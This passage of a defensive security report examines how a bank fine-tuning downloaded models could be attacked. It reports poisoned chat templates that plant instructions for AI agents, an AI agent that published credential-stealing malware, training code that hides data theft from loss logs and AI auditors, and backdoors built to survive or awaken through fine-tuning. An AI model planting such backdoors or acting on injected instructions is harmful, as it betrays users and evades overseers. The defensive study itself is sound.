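Düzgün, writing for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, the work of two attackers. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The article's title refers to victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

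In the larger campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program after the last tensor of two models. The program could not start by itself. The attacker later edited the chat template so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the hidden program. When a particular phrase appeared, the other attacker's template inserted a false instruction meant for AI agents that can run commands.

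These attacks need a person who reads the model's answers or an agent that acts on them. A fraud classifier has neither, because it only returns a score. A poisoned template matters more for a language model that summarises suspicious cases for investigators. It could also corrupt the fields a language model extracts for the scorer. Pickle files, custom model classes and the flaws in transformers are as dangerous for a classifier as for a chat model, because the code runs during loading.

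ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog into a case from 24 November. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model that could run code through custom classes, pickle files or its chat template. The code collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after publishing the model, the agent tested it on its own machine and posted its own keys.

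Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, only code, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, and nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

### Why scanner counts disagree

Dividing five by 3.27 million does not give a reliable estimate of how rare malicious models are, because Düzgün's figure is for GGUF models still online on one day, and Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days earlier. Judging by their names, two of those 13 were the malicious models, nine were tests and two were places to put stolen data.

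Siddiq and colleagues show how much the tool matters. They ran four scanners on the same 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code:

| Scanner | Repositories flagged | Most frequent finding, as a share of the scanner's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | Use of Python's "assert" statement (78%) |
| YARA | 6.98% | Data resembling a 3D-graphics file format (83%) |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | Comparisons whose timing might leak a secret (98%) |
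| Semgrep | 4.60% | Use of the NumPy library in PyTorch code (42%) |

Almost none of this is malware. Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep look mainly for careless programming, and YARA looks for predefined byte patterns. So a headline that 7% of repositories are "unsafe" and another that five models are malicious can both be correct. Neither figure, nor any other from these studies, measures the chance that the example bank's next download contains malware.

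### What an intruder gets from the training machine

If malicious code runs on the machine where the example bank fine-tunes its classifier, credentials are the quickest thing for an attacker to steal. The code in JFrog's case looked for keys in the machine's running processes, and Pluto Security lists cloud keys, remote-login keys and database passwords among what an attacker could take. The intruder can use these to move to systems unrelated to fraud detection.

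The machine holds the payment histories, the adapter and the validation results. The validation results would be useful to a fraudster because they show, for a typical month, which 6,000 frauds the model would have blocked and which 4,000 it would have let through.

An intruder who can write to the disk can do longer-lasting harm by altering the classifier's decisions. They could change some labels before the next training run, or replace the adapter before the bank signs it. The bank's signature would still verify, because the bank would have signed the wrong file.

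### Code that makes the model memorise customer data

Li and colleagues showed that cutting off the network during training doesn't fully prevent theft, at least for models that generate text. In their scenario, the victim fine-tunes a downloaded model on a machine with no outside connection, using the publisher's Python code to define the model. The attacker never accesses that machine and later sees only the finished model's answers.

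During training, the malicious code searches each batch of text for strings that look like passwords, account numbers or other secrets. It assigns each one a numbered query and trains the model to respond to that query with the secret and a short check code. The malicious code leaves its own contribution out of the reported loss, the error figure that engineers watch, so the extra training doesn't show up there directly. After the model is deployed, the attacker sends the queries in order and uses the check codes to tell real secrets from invented ones.

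Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in public data sets of programming tasks, medical questions and emails, at 0.37% of the text. They then fine-tuned a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters with LoRA. The attack recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the secrets exactly, while performance on the main task fell by between 1% and 2.9%. An earlier attack that tampered only with the weights recovered none. When the secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the attack recovered 66.9% of them from the same model and 84.8% from an 8-billion-parameter model.

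Payment descriptions probably contain a much higher share of reference and account numbers than that. A model might not memorise them all, but the code could select only the card numbers.

Four code scanners raised no alerts, and none of 30 audits by AI models (20 by Gemini 3 Pro and 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol) identified the theft. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person who traced the data through the code by hand might find it. A bank could also notice that training took 13.8% longer, if it had timed the same model with clean code.

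A fraud classifier returns a score instead of text, so this method doesn't carry over directly, but classifiers can also leak training data. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, studied malicious training software that couldn't communicate with the attacker who wrote it. When the attacker later obtained the weights of a text classifier, they could recover 70% of its 10,000 training documents, and the classifier was no less accurate. One of the paper's methods hides data in the least significant bit of each weight, where a change hardly affects the output.

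An adapter the size of Mastercard's, with 60.5 million weights, could hold one bit per weight this way, or about 7.6 megabytes. At 100 bytes per record, that is enough for about 75,000 payments, less than 1% of the example bank's monthly total. This assumes the adapter still works after the bits are changed, which is less certain for 16-bit weights than for longer ones.

Song and colleagues also recovered data using only the model's answers. They added artificial training examples whose labels encoded the secret data, then sent the same inputs to the finished model and read the labels back. They reconstructed 17 faces from a classifier that had only two possible answers.

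Whether a payment passes or fails also reveals one bit. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so an attacker would need up to 54 payments to recover each number, even if the model had memorized it perfectly. The attacker would also have to control the model's exact inputs, which is difficult when the bank fills in the customer's history itself. For customer records, a stolen classifier adapter is therefore a more realistic danger than probing the classifier with payments, and a language model whose text outsiders can read is worse than either. Neither study tested a fraud model.

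The simplest protection is to replace card numbers, account numbers and names before training wherever the model doesn't need them. Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the weights and adds noise, reduced recovery to zero in the tests by Li and colleagues. It also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks where the model had a lot to learn. If Mastercard's model lost half of its improvement, its F1 would be about 83% instead of 96.75%. Malicious code from the publisher can also switch the protection off.

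### Scanning and restricted loading

Hugging Face's Picklescan checks files against a list of dangerous functions. An attacker can use a function that isn't on the list or reach a listed one indirectly, and Kellas and colleagues built a model of each kind that passed two leading scanners. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* describes two malicious models that evaded Picklescan in 2025. They were in an unusual compression format, and their pickle files were broken partway through. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python runs a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so the malicious instructions ran before Python reached the break. Hugging Face removed both models and improved the scanner.

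*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an upload that evaded scanners by using an old PyTorch loading method. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, about 1/30,000 the size of the language model it was presented as, so comparing file sizes would have exposed it.

A restricted loader is stronger because it allows only the functions on a list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, and it would have blocked the pickle files in JFrog's case. But it also blocks some harmless models, so people turn it off. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 15.4% contained a model that the loader blocks. PickleBall, their alternative, derives a separate list for each machine-learning library. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. However, a restricted pickle loader has no effect on Python files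 that the user has agreed to run.

### Loading and training in isolation

The example bank gets better protection if it assumes that any download might run code, and arranges for that code to find nothing worth taking:

1. One machine downloads a pinned revision and verifies it. This machine has no customer data and no credentials for other systems.
2. If the weights are in pickle, a temporary machine with no network connection opens them with a restricted loader and saves them as safetensors. The bank then deletes that machine.
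3. The training machine receives the safetensors file, the tokenizer files and a configuration that an engineer has compared with the standard one. It receives no Python code from the publisher, and the library's own code defines the model.
4. Training runs without internet access, and only the adapter and the necessary logs leave the machine.

The bank should be just as suspicious of downloaded data sets, since attackers used a malicious one to break into Hugging Face in July. Converting the weights doesn't remove any backdoor they contain. The third step also fails if the model needs the publisher's own code. An engineer then has to trace or rewrite that code, or the bank has to choose another model. Switching is usually cheaper for a classifier, because several open-weight models would do.

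The network block has to include Hugging Face. The malware in JFrog's case sent the stolen keys there, so a rule that let the training machine contact only Hugging Face would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends that machines that must download from the site be unable to upload to it. A full block would also have stopped attacks using the configuration flaw that Pluto Security found, unless the second repository was already on the machine.

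Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends limiting outgoing traffic, separating networks and handling credentials carefully (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). The example bank could apply this advice by giving each training run a key that can read only that run's data and expires when the run ends.

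## Backdoors in pretrained weights that survive fine-tuning

A safe file format and an isolated machine protect against malicious code in a downloaded model, but they don't change its weights. If a malicious publisher has trained hidden behaviour into the weights, the example bank depends on its own fine-tuning to remove it. Fine-tuning removes some backdoors but only weakens others, and a few work only if the victim fine-tunes the model.

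### What counts as a backdoor

Let f be the classifier, x an ordinary input and T(x) the same input after an attacker has added a trigger, such as a particular phrase in a payment reference. The model has a backdoor if both of these hold:

- On ordinary inputs, f(x) is correct about as often as a clean model's answer.
- On inputs with the trigger, f(T(x)) = y*, where y* is the answer the attacker chose.

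For the example bank, y* is a score below 10%, which lets the payment pass. The trigger must be something a fraudster can add without making the fraud fail. A phrase in the reference field would work, but the fraudster can't use the age of the victim's account because the bank fills that in.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive y*. This can mislead in fraud work, because the bank's classifier already passes 40% of frauds without any trigger. If a backdoor works on one in five of the 60% that the bank would have blocked, the attack success rate is 52%, but the backdoor accounts for only 12 points of that. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) also reports a stricter "flip rate", which counts only the inputs whose answer the trigger changes. In this example, it would be 12%.

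In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger and then changes the model to respond to it. In evasion, the fraudster searches for an input that the unmodified model misclassifies. An ordinary error, such as missing a fraud that looks like a normal purchase, needs no attacker. Bias is a consistent error about one kind of customer or payment, such as blocking too many people who have just moved abroad. Ordinary errors and bias both occur on ordinary inputs, so the bank can find them in its validation data if it looks at the right group.

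A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from a shortcut the model learned by accident. A fine-tuned model might pass every payment to a certain charity because the publisher trained it to, which is a backdoor. It might also do so because the bank's records happened to contain no fraud involving that charity. In that case the model has learned a shortcut, and a fraudster who exploits it is practising evasion. The model behaves identically in both cases, so testing its answers can reveal the weakness but can't establish that anyone planted it.

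### The argument that fine-tuning is a cure

Researchers have widely treated fine-tuning on clean data as a defence against backdoors, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Dormant Backdoor*. Applied to the example bank, the argument goes like this:

1. The bank fine-tunes on clean data.
2. Fine-tuning overwrites whatever the bank's task doesn't use.
3. The bank's task doesn't use the backdoor, so the backdoor goes.

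Whether the data is clean depends partly on what happens after the first release. If a fraudster uses the trigger and customers complain, the next training set will contain triggered payments labelled as fraud, which teach the model to ignore the trigger. If nobody complains, those payments will be labelled as legitimate and reinforce the backdoor. Attackers can also plant new backdoors through the bank's data, as a later section explains. The experiments below use data that nobody has tampered with, which is the most favourable case for the argument.

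### Why clean data leaves some weights alone

Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, each weight's gradient is the input it multiplies times the error signal at the layer's output. If that input is zero in every training case, so is the gradient. For example, a language model stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and the list for a word that never occurs in the bank's data gets no gradient.

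Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, even if the training data doesn't use it. The effect is usually tiny. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, an unused weight shrinks by about 0.2% over 10,000 steps.

A backdoor also relies on weights that ordinary inputs do use, and fine-tuning changes those. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out what one training step does to the backdoor. Let θ stand for the weights, η for the learning rate, L_FT for the victim's training error and L_P for the backdoor's error, which is low when the backdoor works. Then, for a small step:

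L_P(θ − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

The last term multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor by increasing its error. If the sum is zero, the backdoor doesn't change, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. Fine-tuning therefore removes a backdoor only where the two kinds of training conflict, and an attacker can prepare the weights to avoid that conflict. Kurita and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for negative sums. They also chose rare words as triggers and gave them starting values typical of words associated with the target answer.

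The experiments used BERT, an early language model. In sentiment classification, the trigger made the model label 100% of negative reviews positive, even after the victim had fine-tuned every weight and even when the attacker had prepared the attack on a different set of reviews. Spam detection, the tested task closest to fraud detection, was the hardest to attack. An attacker who knew the victim's data got 57.8% of spam messages classified as legitimate, with almost no loss of performance on mail without the trigger. An attacker who had only a different email collection succeeded with 60.5%, but the model's F1 on mail without the trigger fell from 99.0% to 68.8%, a drop the victim would probably notice.

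Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam resists the attack because its signals are strong. Frauds that a classifier catches with near certainty may be equally hard to flip, while those scoring just above the 10% threshold need only a small drop in score to be missed.

### How much survives in newer models

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three Qwen models that act as coding agents. Each backdoor worked every time at first. The researchers then trained the models for 3,000 steps on clean examples that the attacker had never seen. In a second version, the attacker trained the backdoored model further before release, to strengthen the backdoor and bring its gradients into line with those of ordinary training. The attack success rates after clean fine-tuning were:

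| Model size | Ordinary backdoor | Hardened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 21% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 74% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 37% |

More clean training lowered the 20% figure but didn't bring it to zero. Even a low success rate is dangerous in a coding agent, because the one in this experiment was trained to send a file of passwords to the attacker and needs to do so only once. A low rate is less useful to a fraudster. Of 50 triggered frauds, the example bank's classifier would miss 20 even without the backdoor. If the backdoor worked on 20% of the other 30, six more would get through, compared with about 22 more at 74%.

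Other backdoors survived much better. *Malice in Agentland* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents with backdoored base models were trained on thousands of clean examples. They still obeyed the trigger more than 90% of the time on airline customer-service tasks and every time on web tasks. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. After 25 passes over 9,000 clean examples at ordinary learning rates, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Only a learning rate of 0.0001 combined with weight decay of at least 0.1 removed the backdoor completely.

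The experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is closer to a bank's situation because the victim fine-tuned a backdoored language model to classify text, specifically news articles. The backdoor made the original model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. It still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning, while the model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model with a clean base. Training on a wide vocabulary is less likely to protect the bank against this kind of trigger, because it depends on the input's length rather than on particular words.

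In several of these studies, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate weakens the backdoor, but it can also reduce accuracy. When Kurita and colleagues raised the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, attack success in sentiment classification fell from 100% to 65%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.3% to 90.1%. For a bank that blocks only 0.25% of payments, a similar loss of accuracy could matter more than a backdoor that may not exist.

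Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove a backdoor by adding another. They started with a model containing a backdoor they treated as unknown, then trained in a second one whose trigger they knew. This step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original backdoor survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour. The team then trained the second backdoor away, and the original's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. These results are encouraging, but the method requires the defender to put a backdoor into the model on purpose, and the tests covered one 8-billion-parameter model.

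Attack results also vary a lot between models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran published attacks under common conditions and found that some methods that edit weights directly no longer worked on modern open models. They also found that success didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. A bank therefore can't infer its risk from results for a different base model.

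### Frozen layers and adapters

If a bank freezes part of the model, fine-tuning leaves any backdoor weights in that part unchanged. Latent Backdoor, an older attack on image models, depended on this. Jin and colleagues report that its success rate was 99% with some layers frozen and 0% when the victim trained all of them. Even without freezing, fine-tuning tends to change the early layers of a language model less than the later ones, according to *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), and attackers have exploited the difference.

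LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only the adapter's matrices A and B. Training on clean cases changes A only along the directions of the activations those cases produce. If the trigger's activation is orthogonal to all of them, A responds to it as it did at its random initialization, so training has not adjusted the adapter to cancel the backdoor in W.

This suggests that backdoors should easily survive LoRA, but the measurements are mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues tested two older image attacks, BadNets and Blended, on a model that the victim then fine-tuned with LoRA on one of five new data sets. Attack success was above 90% before fine-tuning and ranged from 4.5% to 86% afterwards, depending on the data set. The adapter left the backdoor's weights unchanged but disrupted the backdoor to varying degrees by changing the signals around them.

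Monthly adapter retraining doesn't gradually weaken a backdoor if the bank starts each new adapter from the same base model. The backdoor is intact at the start of every run, and each new adapter could leave it working. Full fine-tuning that continues from last month's weights accumulates changes, which may weaken the backdoor over time.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning awakens

In a newer kind of attack, the published model ignores the trigger until the victim's own training on clean data activates the backdoor. The attacker arranges for the sum in Kurita's formula to be positive, so that each step of the victim's training also trains the backdoor. The argument for fine-tuning as a cure doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that the backdoor already works when the model arrives.

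To do this, the attacker rehearses the victim's fine-tuning. In *Dormant Backdoor*, the rehearsal consists of a few training steps on public images, which turn the published weights θ into a forecast of the fine-tuned weights θ′. The attacker then adjusts θ, along with the trigger, to make this total as small as possible:

L(f_θ′(T(x)), y*) + λ_u L(f_θ′(x), y) + λ_s D(f_clean(x), f_θ(x))

L measures how far an answer is from the desired one, y is the correct label, and D measures how much the published model's answers differ from those of a clean one. The first term rewards a backdoor that works after fine-tuning, the second keeps the fine-tuned model accurate, and the third makes the published model look clean. The weights λ_u and λ_s balance the three terms. When Li and colleagues dropped the third term, the backdoor was already 99% effective before fine-tuning and so was easy to find.

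The researchers tested the attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The victim fine-tuned it with LoRA on 16 examples per class from each of five image collections. The trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards, with little loss of accuracy. When the victim trained all the weights instead, the trigger still worked 96.5% of the time on one of the collections. Sixteen examples per class is very little training, though, and a bank with thousands of labelled frauds would move the weights much further from the forecast.

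In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their method, FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors), simulates 50 steps of training on general instructions. It also adds random noise to the weights so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact course of training. In the main experiment, they planted a tendency to mention a fast-food brand. Before the user fine-tuned it, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, mentioned the brand in 0.3% of answers. After fine-tuning on programming, mathematics or medical questions, it did so in 44% to 65% of answers. After fine-tuning on general instructions, which directly taught the model to answer without the brand name, the figure was 0.6%.

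Most of these behaviours aren't strictly backdoors, because after fine-tuning they appear on ordinary inputs, where a bank validating its fine-tuned model would see them. In an appendix, however, Gloaguen and colleagues made the brand name appear only when the question contained a keyword, which ordinary validation would probably miss.

FAB's success also depends on how the user fine-tunes the model. A Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on medical questions under the standard settings, included the brand name in 43.6% of its answers. The rate dropped to 8.8% with LoRA and to 0.6% when the user doubled the learning rate. It was 0.4% with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training rule than the usual AdamW.

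Poison-then-Hide, the most recent of the three attacks, targets image models whose owners retrain every weight. The attacker first finds a trigger that works on ten models fine-tuned as a rehearsal. They then train the published model on the trigger and a task like the victim's, and finally train it to stop responding to the trigger. On overhead photographs of land, the backdoor was 99.5% effective after the second stage, 0.01% after the third and 87% after the victim's fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues found that four earlier attacks of this kind mostly failed under the same conditions.

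The table compares the three attacks, using one test of each:

| Attack and test | As published | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant Backdoor, everyday objects | 0.3% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| FAB, brand name in medical answers | 0.3% | 43.6% | 8.8% |
| Poison-then-Hide, land from above | 0.01% | 87% | Not tested |

Poison-then-Hide reached 55% in a single LoRA run on a smaller model and a different task (reading house numbers). The studies differ in model, task and amount of training, so they don't settle whether an adapter makes a bank safer against this kind of attack. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't explain how clean training restores a hidden backdoor.

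Testing the published model for triggers may miss these attacks because the backdoor is not yet active. The bank has to repeat the test on the fine-tuned model. The next section discusses how well such tests work.

### What the attacker must know about the task

An attacker who publishes a model rarely knows which bank will download it. Poison-then-Hide still requires the attacker to anticipate the type of task and the meaning of the target answer, and to collect a small set of similar examples. The attacker doesn't need the victim's own data. In one test, the attacker used one collection of aerial photographs and the victim fine-tuned on another, and the flip rate was still 87%.

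The attack failed when the attacker's data looked too different from the victim's. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor on photographs of house numbers and had the victim fine-tune on handwritten digits. Both datasets had the same ten labels, and the fine-tuned model was 99.4% accurate, but the flip rate fell from 45% to 0.04%. The backdoor also weakened or disappeared when the victim's training data included most of the images used to prepare it, with their correct labels. A bank can't rely on this because it doesn't know which examples the attacker used.

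Li, Wang and colleagues state that Dormant Backdoor needs no knowledge of the victim's task, but they attribute its success to the model representing a concept such as "dog" in much the same way in every image collection. The attack therefore still needs a target that means the same thing in the attacker's data and the victim's. "Legitimate payment" may not be such a target, because what counts as normal depends on the bank's customers and on how the bank builds its features.

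Gloaguen and colleagues found that knowing the user's task can even make the attack less effective. FAB worked best when the attacker rehearsed fine-tuning on general instructions, and for each rehearsal data set it worked worst when the user fine-tuned on that same data. A publisher of a general language model could use this approach without choosing a victim.

How the victim adapts the model can matter as much as the data. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image models that activates only if the victim uses prompt learning, which trains a small addition to the input instead of the model's weights. The victim must also match the model's outputs to the new labels in the way the publisher recommends. Then the trigger worked nearly 99% of the time. When the attacker's practice data was too different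 from the victim's, the trigger still worked, but the model was almost useless for its intended task. Security researchers have no record of the attack in a deployed system.

### Copying the model's behaviour into a fresh one

A bank can use distillation instead of fine-tuning the suspect weights. It trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the suspect model, the teacher, on clean data. The student uses none of the teacher's weights, and if the clean data never contains the trigger, the student is never trained on the teacher's response to it.

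Distillation works very well against conventional backdoors. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled image classifiers containing four well-known backdoors. Each backdoor worked at least 96% of the time in the teacher but less than 1% of the time in the student.

The researchers then built a backdoor that distillation does pass on. For the trigger, they searched clean images for a visual pattern that already occurs in about 3% to 5% of them, and trained the teacher to give the target answer whenever it appears. The student then learns the teacher's false answers from ordinary images. To use the backdoor, the attacker copies the pattern into another image, which worked between 95% and 99% of the time in the students. This breaks the assumption that the task doesn't use the backdoor, because clean inputs regularly activate it.

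The backdoor disappeared when the images used for distillation included none from the target class. This doesn't help a bank, whose target class would be legitimate payments. Cutting the teacher's share of the training signal from 70% to 50%, with the true labels making up the rest, lowered the attack success rate of one version of the backdoor from 95% to 53%, but another version stayed at 95%. Training the student only on the bank's own labels would avoid inheriting the backdoor, but it would also make the teacher unnecessary.

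A backdoor tied to common features also measurably reduces the model's performance. Suppose an attacker makes the example bank's model pass every payment with a pattern found in 3% of frauds, or 300 frauds a month. The model would otherwise have caught about 180 of them, so recall falls from 60% to 58.2%. Missing 180 more frauds is well outside the chance variation of about 49 a month. However, the bank would notice the drop only if it had a clean model to compare with. Otherwise, it would assume 58.2% was normal for this model. Lee and colleagues saw a similar drop in backdoored teacher models, which were about two to four percentage points less accurate than one of the same type without a backdoor.

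### How far the results reach a fraud classifier

None of these studies used fraud data to test whether a backdoor in pretrained weights survives the victim's fine-tuning. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of a model that chooses among permitted answers, gives a backdoored fraud-review decision as an example, but its backdoor experiments covered customer-support routing, subscription cancellations and the severity of reported issues.

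The 2020 spam experiment is probably the closest to fraud detection in subject, but a test of Poison-then-Hide on tissue images may be the closest in structure. The model had two possible answers, and the attacker wanted "no tumour", much as a fraudster wants "legitimate". For one model, tested on images from a hospital that the victim hadn't trained on, the attack success rate was 92% and the flip rate was 72%. The success rate is higher largely because it includes healthy tissue, which the model would have called healthy anyway.

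Most backdoor studies on tabular data plant the backdoor through the task's own training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reached success rates close to 100% in nearly every case, so neural networks for tabular data can hold a backdoor. *CatBack* (2025) tested removal by deleting up to 90% of the neurons in certain layers and fine-tuning for five passes over the data. The backdoor remained strong in one type of network. In another, it disappeared on smaller two-class data sets but survived on a large one. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* describes 2026 experiments on network-intrusion data in which the attacker put the backdoor in the context rows, so the results don't show what a backdoor in inherited weights can do.

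A backdoor in a general-purpose tabular model would have to work without the standard input format that the image attacks relied on. Every image model receives pixels, but each bank has its own columns, scales and ways of summarising a customer's history. The publisher has to guess which fields the bank will use and which of them a fraudster can control. If the bank adds a randomly initialised input layer, the trigger also has to pass through weights that the publisher never saw.

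Text does not present this obstacle, because payment references and customer messages reach a language model in roughly the form in which the fraudster typed them, and examples of both are easy to find publicly or invent. The most likely place for an inherited backdoor is therefore a language model that reads text and supplies fields to a separate scorer, even if the bank trained that scorer from scratch.

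## Testing a model for a hidden backdoor

Before release, the example bank checks its classifier on payments it held back from training. Suppose the model has a backdoor that passes any payment with a certain phrase in the reference field, and that 200 of a month's 10,000 frauds carry the phrase. A clean model would catch 60% of those 200, or 120. The backdoored model misses them all, so it catches 5,880 frauds in the month instead of 6,000, and recall falls from 60% to 58.8%.

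That drop is larger than chance usually produces, but without a clean model for comparison the bank would probably take 58.8% as normal. Before the first release, the backdoor doesn't lower recall on the held-out payments at all, because fraudsters have no reason to use the phrase until the model is live, so those payments don't contain it.

The bank can't find the phrase by guessing either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and the bank would have to try each one on several frauds.

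### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will escape any practical test. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank confirms that the model is accurate on held-out applications. But the company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

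In the formal version, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces another classifier, h̃, and a key. Given any input x, the key yields a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. How much this means depends on what the program may look at:

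| | The bank can only query the model | The bank also has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or sparse PCA is hard |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden signature check | Only the random numbers used in training |

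The first construction uses digital signatures, which the bank already knows from verifying model files. The company builds a signature checker into the model and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the model returns the original classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by studying the weights. An inspector with the weights might still notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

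This would be awkward to use against a payment model. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which takes 86 characters to write in a 64-character alphabet. A long reference field could hold that, but the text would look like gibberish, and the signature would break if the bank shortened or cleaned the field.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, an older method in which the classifier computes

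h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The vectors gᵢ and shifts bᵢ are supposed to be random, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest company draws the gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction. Adding the key to x shifts the angle in nearly every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the decision. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems whose difficulty some modern encryption relies on. A similar construction works for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero). Detecting that backdoor would require solving sparse PCA, a problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Unlike the signature version, the cosine backdoor lets anyone who sees an input before and after the change work out the key and use it on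 other inputs.

### What the proofs leave open

The white-box proof, which applies when the bank has the weights, covers only a single layer of untrained random features. It doesn't cover the models a bank is likely to download, such as Llama, which has many layers, all trained by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The proof also isn't evidence that anyone has planted one, or that the backdoors in published experiments are hard to find.

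Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, summarises later proofs that backdoors can also be undetectable in pretrained image models and, for one class of deep networks, even to inspectors with unlimited computing power. All of these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who trains the model on poisoned examples is more limited, because the model has to learn the rule that recognises the trigger. On this argument, a rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted by training, and an inspector with the weights can reconstruct one that is learnable. If Kaneko is right, the bank has a fair chance of finding a backdoor planted by training, but much less chance of finding one built directly into the weights.

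### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to the earlier result by showing that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Its example is a tax authority whose fraud-screening model came from a dishonest supplier.

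The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

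A similar trick works for a model if the true answers follow a simple rule. If the correct score is a linear function f, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender can therefore calculate the score of a suspicious payment x from the model's answers on two random-looking inputs, x + r and r. An attacker who corrupted enough of those answers to interfere would also ruin the model's overall accuracy, which the bank can check.

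The method makes no assumptions about the suspect model, but it makes strong assumptions about the data. One version requires the true labels to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Another requires yes-or-no inputs and labels close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Nobody has shown that fraud labels meet either condition. If fraud followed a nearly linear rule, the bank could train its own small model and wouldn't need the downloaded one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

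Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers is simpler but protects less. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a triggered payment, so that every noisy copy of it also passes as legitimate. The 2022 paper gives a guarantee for this approach only if the defender knows how much the trigger changes the input.

### Reconstructing the trigger

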